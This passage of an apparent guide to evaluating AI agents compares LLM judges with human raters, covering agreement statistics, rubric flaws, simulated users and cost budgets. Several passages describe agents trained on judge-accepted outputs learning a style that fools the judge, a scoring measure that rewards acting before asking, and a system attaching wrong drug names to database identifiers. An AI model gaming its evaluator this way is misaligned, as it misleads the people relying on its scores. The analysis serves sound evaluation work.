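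The researchers generated 100 questions for each program. They checked whether the system chose the right program and called it correctly, and for DIGEST they also graded the written answer:

| Program | Right tool chosen | Correct call | Answer accepted by experts | Answer accepted by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness Centrality | 0.99 | 0.95 | not graded | not graded |
| TrustRank | 1.00 | 0.98 | not graded | not graded |
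| DIAMOnD | 1.00 | 0.96 | not graded | not graded |
| DIGEST | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The questions contained keywords that pointed to the intended program, which probably raised the tool scores. A doctor who has never heard of TrustRank would give the system fewer such clues.

The test was designed to separate errors in choosing a tool from errors in explaining its result. If these errors are independent, a DIGEST question gets both a correct call and an acceptable answer 54% of the time (0.79 × 0.68). Süwer and colleagues conclude that users can trust the system's underlying analyses. That is reasonable for the first three programs, but less so for DIGEST, where about one call in five was wrong.

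Another test used 174 questions about the database, with an answer key that came largely from language models. Gemini wrote questions, Qwen Coder turned them into database queries, and DeepSeek checked whether each query matched its question, before a final review and correction. The researchers discarded any query that failed or returned nothing, which removed questions whose correct answer is "none" and those that Qwen Coder could not translate. The system's F1 of 0.74 may therefore overstate how well it answers real users' questions.

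### What the gap between 0.68 and 0.29 can show

If the experts and the judge each graded all 100 DIGEST answers, the 95% intervals are about 58% to 76% for the experts and 21% to 39% for the judge. Random variation in which questions were chosen can't explain a gap that large. Süwer and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge, which they say penalised summaries whose underlying information was correct.

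They do not report how many experts took part, whether the experts knew the judge's verdicts, what rubric anyone used, or which model acted as judge. They also give only the two averages, which are compatible with very different judges:

| The judge's 29 acceptances | Agreement with experts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 68 answers that the experts accepted | 61% | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
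| Unrelated to the experts' verdicts | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| All among the 32 answers that the experts rejected | 3% | 0 | 0.09 | −0.91 |

In the first case, the judge is too strict, but its acceptances are reliable. In the second, its verdicts contain no information about the experts' opinion. The counts for all four combinations of expert and judge verdicts would show which case is closest to the truth.

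The experts' score could also be too high. According to the paper, experts monitored the automated judging and corrected it where necessary. If they reviewed only the answers that the judge had rejected, they reversed 39 of 71 verdicts but would have missed any bad answers that it had accepted. Experts who had helped to build the system might also have judged its answers too leniently.

Alternatively, the experts and the judge may have applied different criteria. In an example from the supplement, a user asks about the genes and pathways involved in colorectal cancer. The answer quotes DIGEST's p-values as 0.271, 0.236 and 0.083, all above the usual 0.05 threshold, yet reports that the analysis "identified several key biological processes". A grader who checks whether the answer repeats DIGEST's output would accept it, while one who checks whether the conclusion follows would reject it. Nobody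 has reported how the experts or the judge would have graded this answer, but different criteria could produce a large gap without either side making a mistake.

### Errors between the tested steps

The supplement also contains errors that none of these scores would detect. In an example about Huntington's disease, TrustRank returns a list of drugs by their identifiers in DrugBank, a public database. When the user asks for research on these drugs, the system misidentifies DB00289 and DB00472 as nivolumab and pembrolizumab, two cancer immunotherapies, and writes a literature review about those immunotherapies. In DrugBank, the identifiers belong to atomoxetine, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and fluoxetine, an antidepressant.

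Süwer and colleagues did not evaluate the literature search because it uses Semantic Scholar, an established search engine. But a reliable search engine can't prevent the mistake, which arose when a model attached names to the identifiers. The contract agent would make the same kind of error if it looked up the right contract number and then discussed the wrong supplier.

The researchers also did not grade written answers for the first three programs, reasoning that the system returns their output without interpreting it. But according to one answer in the supplement, a higher DIAMOnD score means a closer connection, and according to another, a lower score does. The firm should therefore grade some complete answers from every part of its system, including the parts it expects to return output without interpreting it.

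### Small validation studies

Other teams report how closely their judge agreed with people on a small labelled sample. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score each turn of an agent's run on tasks such as reconciling sales records or planning a trip. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether phone agents can infer a user's habits from past activity and ask about anything else they need to know. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that must act on photos and screenshots. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) uses judges to grade the test tasks themselves, for example on whether the expected behaviour follows the company's policy.

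| Study | What people rated | Raters | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 50 turns from 25 tasks, with four scores per turn | Three, with their scores averaged | Kappa 0.85 |
| Ning and colleagues | 100 runs | Two, with 50 different runs each | 97%, kappa 0.94 |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 runs | Three, with a majority vote | 86%, kappa 0.71 |
| Koren and colleagues | 50 test tasks | One | Kendall's tau-b 0.32 to 0.67 |

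Tau-b is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable because the tasks and rating scales differ.

Only two of the studies have the data to compare how well the judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the three annotators had an average kappa of 0.78, and the judge agreed with their majority somewhat less than they agreed with each other. In *ClawTrack*, the human kappa was 0.87, and the judge agreed with the annotators' average slightly less than they agreed with each other. A judge as good as an individual annotator should agree with the average more closely than that, which weighs against Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the judge does about as well as one.

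In *iPrefBench*, no run had two human raters. If one of them was careless or unusually strict, the agreement figure can't reveal it.

### How much 97 agreements in 100 can prove

On *iPrefBench*, the judge and the human rater gave the same verdict on 97 of 100 runs. The usual formula for a margin of error gives 97% plus or minus 3.3 points, which goes above 100%. Wilson's interval avoids this problem. With p as the observed share, n as the number of runs and z = 1.96:

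( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.989 ± 0.039) / 1.038 = 0.915 to 0.990

The result is compatible with a true disagreement rate between the judge and people of about 1% to 8% of runs. Such a judge can separate Claude Opus 5, which completed 47.7% of the tasks, from Qwen 3.8-27B, which completed 26.2%. It is less useful for deciding whether Claude Sonnet 5 (39.2%) is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.2%), because they differ by only four of the 130 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, although a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the same task verdict 96.4% of the time.

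The interval describes the sample as a whole. If the 100 runs were spread evenly over the seven agents, each agent would have about 14. Even if the judge and the rater agreed on all 14, that agent's true disagreement rate could be as high as about 19%.

Agreement was also higher on whole tasks (97%) than on individual criteria (95.7%). With about five criteria per task, the graders disagreed on roughly 21 criteria in 100 runs, but reached different overall verdicts on only three runs. A run fails if it misses any criterion, so if both graders fail it on one, a disagreement about another doesn't change the verdict. The 97% is the relevant figure for estimating a success rate, but the 95.7% is more relevant to a developer who uses the judge to find out what went wrong.

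### Why 200 scores are not 200 observations

Wu and colleagues compare 200 pairs of scores, but these come from only 50 turns. The judge scores each turn on four qualities:

- goal alignment, or whether the agent is working towards the right sub-goal;
- efficiency;
- use of the available information;
- verification of results.

The judge gives all four scores in one response, so if it misreads what a tool returned, several of them may be wrong together. The researchers were aware of this risk and instructed the judge in its prompt not to give similar scores because of one overall impression.

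A standard adjustment for such clusters, with m scores per turn and a correlation of ρ between their errors, is:

effective number of scores = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With four scores per turn and a ρ of 0.5, the 200 pairs provide as much information as 200 / 2.5 = 80 independent pairs. With a ρ of 1, they provide as much as 50. The study does not report ρ. Scores for the four qualities correlated at 0.49 to 0.67 across whole runs, but ρ measures the correlation between the judge's errors. Each task also supplied two of the turns, so a flaw in its rubric could affect both. The firm would learn more from its own test by using one step from each of 50 runs than two steps from each of 25.

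### Shared instructions test consistency

In *ClawTrack* the annotators used the same rubrics as the judge, and in *MM-ToolSandBox* they received the judge's prompts. Ma and colleagues did this so that any disagreement would come from the judging and not from differences in information. This is a sound way to test whether a judge applies its instructions as people would, but it can't show whether the instructions reward the right things, because a judge and three annotators who follow the same bad criterion will agree.

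One *ClawTrack* rubric covers a task in which an agent reconciles three files of sales records. The agent scores 0.8 to 1.0 for efficiency if it reads all three files in a single call, and 0.4 to 0.6 if it reads them one by one over three turns. Graders using this rubric will agree on which approach scores higher, but a finance director who wants a correct report may not care how the agent read the files.

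Such criteria affect the benchmark's results, because each turn receives the score:

goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information use + 0.2 × verification)

A run's process score is the average over its turns, and a run that averages below 0.60 cannot pass, however good its final result. The validation study tested the four component scores but not the weights or the threshold. Process scores correlated at 0.47 with task outcome scores, which gives the criteria some outside support but leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

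Experts wrote rubrics for 40 of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest from those examples, subject to human review. It also acted as the judge and had the highest average process score of the 20 models on the tasks without images. This doesn't prove favouritism, and four judges' scores correlated at 0.81 on average. But all four used the same rubrics, so their agreement is not evidence that the rubrics are fair to every model.

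*iPrefBench* has a similar limit. Each missing detail in a request has one intended value, and reviewers edited the user's invented history wherever it gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference. These edits removed the doubtful cases, which makes agreement easier. The benchmark also penalises an agent for asking about anything it could have inferred. A language model plays the user, but a real user might welcome such a question before an expensive purchase.

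Koren and colleagues found a possible problem with their criteria when they applied them to τ³-bench, a customer-service agent test that people wrote and corrected by hand. It scored about as low as tests generated by two small Llama models. For consistency between the task description and the expected behaviour, two judges gave it 3.50 and 4.54 out of 10. The researchers point out that τ³-bench often specifies only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. The judges may therefore have measured how detailed the expected behaviour was rather than its consistency with the task description.

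Their human study would not have detected this. The annotator rated tasks from five generated tests, written by models ranging from GPT-5.4 to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge can get a positive tau on such a mixture by separating competently written tasks from poor ones, even if it can't rank the competently written ones against each other.

The firm could test the criteria by giving some memos to lawyers who have not seen the rubric and asking whether they would act on them. If the lawyers often reject memos that score well, the rubric is probably missing something.

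### When the judge's strictness becomes the headline

Ma and colleagues publish the four counts that are missing for ChatDRex:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators accepted | 32 | 12 |
| Annotators rejected | 2 | 54 |

The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.96, so it was strict. The researchers chose it partly for that reason and describe their success rates as a lower bound. But they also report as a main finding that even the best model succeeds less than half the time, based on a rate of 48.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The Rogan-Gladen correction changes this:

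(0.488 + 0.964 − 1) / 0.691 = 0.65

The margin of error is about 15 points. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen 3.5-397B also judged all the runs, and the same correction to their grades gives 55% and 54%. All three estimates assume that each judge errs at the same rates on Opus as on the other agents in the sample. The estimates are all above half, so the finding may reflect the judge's strictness more than the agents' limits.

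The sample was also too small to reveal a judge's bias towards related models. Only 20 of the 100 human-labelled runs came from a Qwen agent. The Qwen judge matched the annotators' majority most often on this sample, at 87%. But on the full set of runs, it scored agents based on Qwen models 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and other agents only 1.3 points higher.

### Simulated users

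Several of these tests use a language model to play the user, which adds another possible source of error. A simulated user might omit a photo or reveal a detail too early, causing the agent to fail even if it made no mistakes.

Ma and colleagues used a second judge to look for such cases. It agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs, but kappa was only 0.14. The annotator found ten runs in which the simulated user had failed. The judge caught four of them and also flagged 17 runs that the annotator considered fine. Accepting every run would have produced 90% agreement. When the researchers removed all the runs that the judge had flagged, the ranking of agents hardly changed. This is weak reassurance, because the judge had missed most of the real failures in the sample.

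Ning and colleagues had better results when they checked the simulated user's replies directly. Of 89 replies, 86 fitted the user's profile and answered exactly what the agent had asked.

A simulated user may be realistic and still not resemble the people who will use the agent. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with a simulated expert and a simulated beginner. On a small set of easy airline tasks, an agent based on Mistral Nemo completed every task at least once in 20 attempts with the expert, but only 60% of the tasks with the beginner. If purchasing staff will use the contract agent, testing it only on requests written by lawyers could overstate how well it will work for them.

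### What teams with agents in use report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), based on interviews and a survey from 2025, gives a rough idea of how common combined evaluation is. A multiple-choice question about evaluation methods had 31 respondents. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges, and 39% used both. As numbers of respondents, the answers divide as follows:

| | Human review | No human review |
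|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 12 | 4 |
| No LLM judge | 11 | 4 |

Respondents with an LLM judge were about as likely to use human review (75%) as those without one (73%), so there is no sign that judges had replaced human reviewers. But the margin of error on the difference is about 31 points, so the survey could have missed a large effect in either direction. The overall figure of 74% is compatible with a true share of 57% to 86%.

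Even those intervals assume a random sample of teams, but practitioners choose whether to answer a survey. Those who are proud of their evaluation may be more willing to describe it, and a team that abandoned its agent has nothing to report. The answers also depend on what each respondent means by human review. An expert who grades a random sample every week and a developer who reads a few outputs before a release would both count, though only the expert could supply the labels needed to correct a judge. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025, and evaluation practice may have changed too.

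### When the judge teaches the agent

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to improve an agent, as training data or as advice in its instructions. The judge's mistakes then affect the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

Suppose the manufacturer trains its contract agent on the memos that its judge accepted. At the judge's earlier error rates, 54 good memos and 12 bad ones pass out of every 100, so 18% of the training examples are bad. These are the bad memos the judge failed to catch, perhaps because they are fluent and confident. If the agent learns to write more like them, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.70 to 0.40 while the share of good memos stays at 60%. The judge would then accept 54 + 24 = 78 memos instead of 66, and the firm would see its acceptance rate rise by 12 points even though the memos were no better.

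Wu and colleagues used their judge in this way. They collected about 20,000 runs by strong models and kept those with a correct outcome and a process score of at least 0.65. They then trained three smaller models on the 5,000 runs with the highest process scores. For comparison, they trained the same models on 5,000 runs chosen at random from those with a correct outcome:

| Model | Tasks passed at least once in three attempts, random → selected | Average task score, random → selected | Average process score, random → selected |
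|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34 → 44 | 0.326 → 0.410 | 0.247 → 0.372 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 → 73 | 0.479 → 0.569 | 0.363 → 0.517 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 67 → 86 | 0.551 → 0.637 | 0.407 → 0.569 |

The first column appears to count tasks out of 229. Its gains are hard to interpret because a pass requires a process score of at least 0.60, and the judge that gives this score also selected the training runs. Some of the extra passes may come from runs that achieved no more than before but used a style the judge scores higher. The task scores are better evidence of improvement because they measure the outcome and depend partly on fixed checks. They rose by 0.08 to 0.09, while the process scores rose by 0.13 to 0.16. Human ratings of the trained models' runs would show whether the additional rise in process scores reflects better work.

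Chong and colleagues change the agent's instructions instead. They break each task into short requirements, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and GPT-4.1 checks the log several times for whether the agent met each one. The majority verdict counts. GPT-4.1 also examines the requirements that the agent missed or that received mixed verdicts, and groups the errors into common types. The researchers then add these errors to the agent's instructions, and in one version a person edits them first. The best gains were 8% to 10% on the paper's own measures.

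The vote would not filter out a mistake that GPT-4.1 makes every time. The mistake could then enter the agent's instructions as advice, and GPT-4.1 would reward the agent for following it. Having a person edit the list first is a safeguard that takes little work, because there are far fewer types of error than runs.

A measure can also reward the wrong behavior even when the judge applies it correctly. One measure in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, by Chong and colleagues, gives more credit for progress made early in a conversation. On one task, Mistral Nemo used its tools immediately and asked questions afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. Both made the same progress by the end, but Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. The paper recommends a different measure for tasks where early progress doesn't matter, and the two agents tied on that measure.

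An agent trained to maximise the first measure might learn to act before asking. Agents in *iPrefBench* already asked too little, and none obtained more than about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. The contract agent, for example, might send a supplier a termination notice before asking whether the firm has found a replacement.

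## What the evaluations cost

The costs of a combined evaluation are running the agent, running the judge, paying the raters, and building and maintaining the rubric and the human-labelled sample. Studies usually report only one or two of these, so a published saving can be much smaller once the others are included.

### Running the agent

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an average of about $1.84 per run. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the cost per task on the leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold (the software that manages the model's tools, memory and retries).

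Costs also vary widely among newer agents, though less than this. In *OSWORLD-PRO*, the test of desktop tasks, Wang and colleagues paid between $0.15 and $9.56 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% of the tasks at $0.51 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% at $9.56 each.

Most of these figures cover one attempt per task, which can't show whether an agent succeeds consistently. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test on which success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. It estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000.

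The firm can save money by running fewer tasks if it only wants to rank agents. Ndzomga tested new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the ranking, but predictions of the agents' full scores were much less reliable. The firm could use this method to compare two versions of its contract agent, but not to estimate what share of memos are sound. The method might also select the wrong tasks, since an intermediate pass rate on interpretive work can mean lawyers disagree about the task.

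### Running the judge

Wang and colleagues also priced their judges, each of which read a whole run in one request. These are the costs per run for four of the set-ups they tested:

| Judge and reasoning effort | Cost per run | Subgoals correctly judged complete or incomplete | Macro-F1 on whether a step made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | $0.82 | 94.1% | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | $0.51 | 93.9% | 69.2 |
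| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum | $0.05 | 91.2% | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | $0.03 | 84.3% | 53.6 |

At maximum effort, Luna costs a sixteenth as much as Sol and is almost as good at judging completion. It does little better than guessing at judging progress, which takes more interpretation. A firm could therefore use a cheap judge for definite questions and pay for a stronger one for questions that need interpretation. Based on the prices, about $0.58 of Sol's $0.82 pays for reading the run, so asking for three verdicts would nearly triple the bill unless the provider discounts repeated input.

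Giving a judge tools can add little to its cost. When Zhuge and colleagues compared judges on DevAI, the agentic judge cost $30.58 for 165 runs and the judge without tools cost $29.63. The agentic judge made more requests but read only the material it selected.

Short outputs cost much less to judge. Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) estimate in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* that an LLM judge costs $0.014 per reply from a technical-support assistant at Dell, or $6.60 for 469 replies. The estimate leaves out the time of two experts who also checked 60 of the replies. If each expert spent five minutes per reply at $100 an hour, their time would have cost $1,000, about 150 times as much as the LLM judge cost for all 469.

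A judge can cost more than the agent it evaluates. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, Hugging Face puts one attempt at $400 and the judging at $66 with the small model o3-mini. With the larger o1, judging would have cost about $830 per paper. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper.

### Paying the raters

Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours to annotate one coding run. The figure comes from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), in which software specialists marked the errors in 148 agent runs. Annotating a coding run took 40 minutes on average, and each of four rounds of verification added about 20 minutes. The two hours are the combined labour of annotation and verification, so a single rater may need much less. They exclude checking facts outside the log, so a lawyer who opens the contracts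 could need more.

The time depends heavily on what the raters have to do:

| Study | Task for the raters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues | Check only the errors that a judge reported | 20 to 30 minutes per run |
| Zhuge and colleagues | Judge six or seven requirements per run, then agree on a verdict | 31 minutes per run, for three people together |
| Arnal and colleagues | Grade a written answer with a rubric, a checklist and a ranking | 50 minutes per answer, for each grader |
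| Deshpande and colleagues | Mark every error, with four rounds of checks | 110 to 120 minutes per run in total |
| Wang and colleagues (*OSWORLD-PRO*) | Label every step of a desktop task | 5 to 20 hours per task, for each annotator |

The figure of 50 minutes per answer for EuroExec comes from Arnal and colleagues' estimate that grading six answers to one question takes five hours. With two graders per question, grading all 413 questions would take 4,130 hours. At an assumed specialist rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $413,000, ten times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on agent runs. The actual cost was probably far lower, because the experts received a stipend based on early-career pay.

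Much of that grading was unnecessary for ranking the six models, because 150 questions were enough to separate them and would have taken only 1,500 hours to grade. The researchers could only know this afterwards, and closely matched models would have needed more questions.

### Building and maintaining the evaluation

The 4,130 hours also exclude time spent writing the questions and checklists. Each question took about 30 attempts to pass the difficulty test, or roughly 12,400 attempts in all. At ten minutes each, those would add another 2,065 hours.

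Setting up the software also takes time. Kapoor and colleagues report that a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for the task. Even with that software, they found a data leak in one scaffold only after paying for its runs, and had to discard the results.

The labels needed to validate a judge can cost far more than running the judge. Wang and colleagues paid $250 to grade all 305 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the human annotations used to check how reliable its grades were took more than 5,000 hours. Other researchers can reuse those labels for the same tasks, but a firm evaluating agents on its own contracts has to produce new ones.

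An evaluation also becomes harder to extend over time. Arnal and colleagues warn that as they lose access to the original experts, adding newer models to EuroExec will become infeasible without repeating the whole study. The manufacturer would face the same problem if two of its six lawyers left.

### The saving on DevAI

Zhuge and colleagues report that their agentic judge saved 97.64% of the cost and 97.72% of the time of human evaluation. Three people spent 58 hours rating the runs and 28.5 hours reaching a consensus. The researchers valued these 86.5 hours at $1,297.50. The judge took 118 minutes and cost $30.58. Both percentages are consistent with these figures, although the paper's cost section swaps them.

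The human cost assumes a minimum wage of $15 an hour, which is unrealistically low for experts in AI. At $100 an hour, the judge's saving rises to 99.6%. But the human evaluators' 86.5 hours of work also supplied the evidence that the judge was reliable, so this first evaluation needed both. The people and the judge together cost $1,328, more than the people alone.

A later evaluation could use fewer human ratings. Suppose people rate a fifth of the runs, 33 out of 165, to check that the judge still works:

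| Hourly rate | People only | Judge only | Judge, plus people on a fifth of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $1,298 | $31 (saves 97.6%) | $290 (saves 77.6%) |
| $50 | $4,325 | $31 (saves 99.3%) | $896 (saves 79.3%) |
| $100 | $8,650 | $31 (saves 99.6%) | $1,761 (saves 79.6%) |

With validation included, the saving is just under 80% at any of these rates, because it depends almost entirely on how many runs people still rate. Both methods also require running the agents, which costs about $632. With that cost included, the saving in the last column is 52% at $15 an hour and 74% at $100.

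### A budget for the contract agent

Suppose the manufacturer wants to estimate its first contract agent's acceptance rate, which is near 60%, to within 5 percentage points. Using human ratings alone, it needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05² = 369 memos

With the judge described earlier (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70) and a very large automated sample, PPI++ reduces the number of memos that lawyers must rate from 369 to 227, or 61.5% as many. At two hours per memo, rating 142 fewer memos saves the firm 284 hours for each lawyer who would have rated every memo.

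The automated sample is not free, however. If the judge scores T memos in total, including the ones that the lawyers rate, the number of human labels needed is:

n = 227 / (1 − 142/T)

With one lawyer per memo at $100 an hour, a label costs $200. Using the leaderboard's average of $1.84 for an agent run and $0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the budget is:

| Memos scored by the judge | Human labels | Cost of labels | Cost of agent and judge | Total |
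|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 369 | $73,800 | $679 | $74,479 |
| 1,000 | 265 | $53,000 | $2,660 | $55,660 |
| 1,700 | 248 | $49,600 | $4,522 | $54,122 |
| 5,000 | 234 | $46,800 | $13,300 | $60,100 |
| 10,000 | 231 | $46,200 | $26,600 | $72,800 |

The cheapest design uses about 1,700 memos and saves $20,400, or 27%. Beyond that, each extra run costs more than it saves in lawyers' time, and at 10,000 memos the saving is almost gone. If the agent has already written 2,000 memos in the course of its work, the firm pays only $1,640 to judge them, needs 245 labels, and saves about $23,200.

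In the cheapest design, lawyers rate about 15% of the memos. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a general rule for this share, in which the best ratio of labels to automated scores varies with the square root of their relative prices:

labels / automated scores = √( (cost of a score / cost of a label) × (variance from calibration / variance from evaluation) )

In that paper's experiment, the best share of expensive labels was about 17%. The researchers used 5%, which still ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. These labels came from a stronger model, not from people, so the percentages don't apply to lawyers, but the square-root rule does. If lawyers' time became four times as expensive, the firm should roughly double the number of automated runs.

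The firm might save more by choosing which memos to label. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops methods for spending a limited budget on expensive ratings only where they are worth the price. These methods help most when the firm can predict where its judge is unreliable.

### When the saving disappears

A weak judge saves little money because the share of labels it can save is at most ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the lawyers'. For the second contract agent, whose persuasive memos caused more judge errors, ρ² is only 0.20, and the best design saves about $8,300 instead of $20,400. A judge with a Youden's J of 0.1 would replace about four labels, saving less than the automated runs cost.

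Cheap labels have the same effect. At the prices above, the saving falls to zero when a label costs about $12, or seven minutes of a lawyer's time. If each agent run costs $9.56, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the threshold rises to about $31, or 18 minutes. A firm whose lawyers can check a memo in ten minutes might therefore do better without a judge if its agent is expensive to run.

Setting up the judge can also cost as much as the judge saves. The lawyers need a rubric anyway, but writing, tuning and testing the judge's prompt is extra work. At $100 an hour, the $20,400 saving would pay for 204 hours of it. If a label takes 40 minutes, as one annotator's pass did in *TRAIL*, the best design saves only about $5,000, or 50 hours of set-up. A firm that repeats the evaluation every quarter can spread this work over several rounds, though a new judge model would mean redoing some of it.

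These savings apply only to estimating an average. If the firm also has a lawyer review the 300 memos with split verdicts, at two hours each, that takes 600 hours, more than twice the 284 hours saved by using the judge.
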